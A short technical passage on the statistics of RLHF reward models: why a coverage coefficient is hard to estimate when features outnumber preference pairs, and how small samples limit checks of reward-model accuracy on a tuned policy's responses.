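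The coefficient is also hard to estimate when there are more features than preference pairs. With 4,096 features and 1,000 pairs, at least 3,096 feature directions have no variation in the data, so the coefficient is infinite if the policy varies in any of them. Adding a small constant to the covariance matrix makes the coefficient finite, but halving the constant then doubles the coefficient in those directions.

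A more direct check is to label new responses from the tuned policy and measure the reward model's accuracy on them. Tang and colleagues did this, using their ground-truth model for the labels, and found that accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data. They used 64 pairs near each of ten checkpoints, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points when accuracy is 70%. A sample this small can show a general decline but will usually miss an error that occurs on one response in a thousand.
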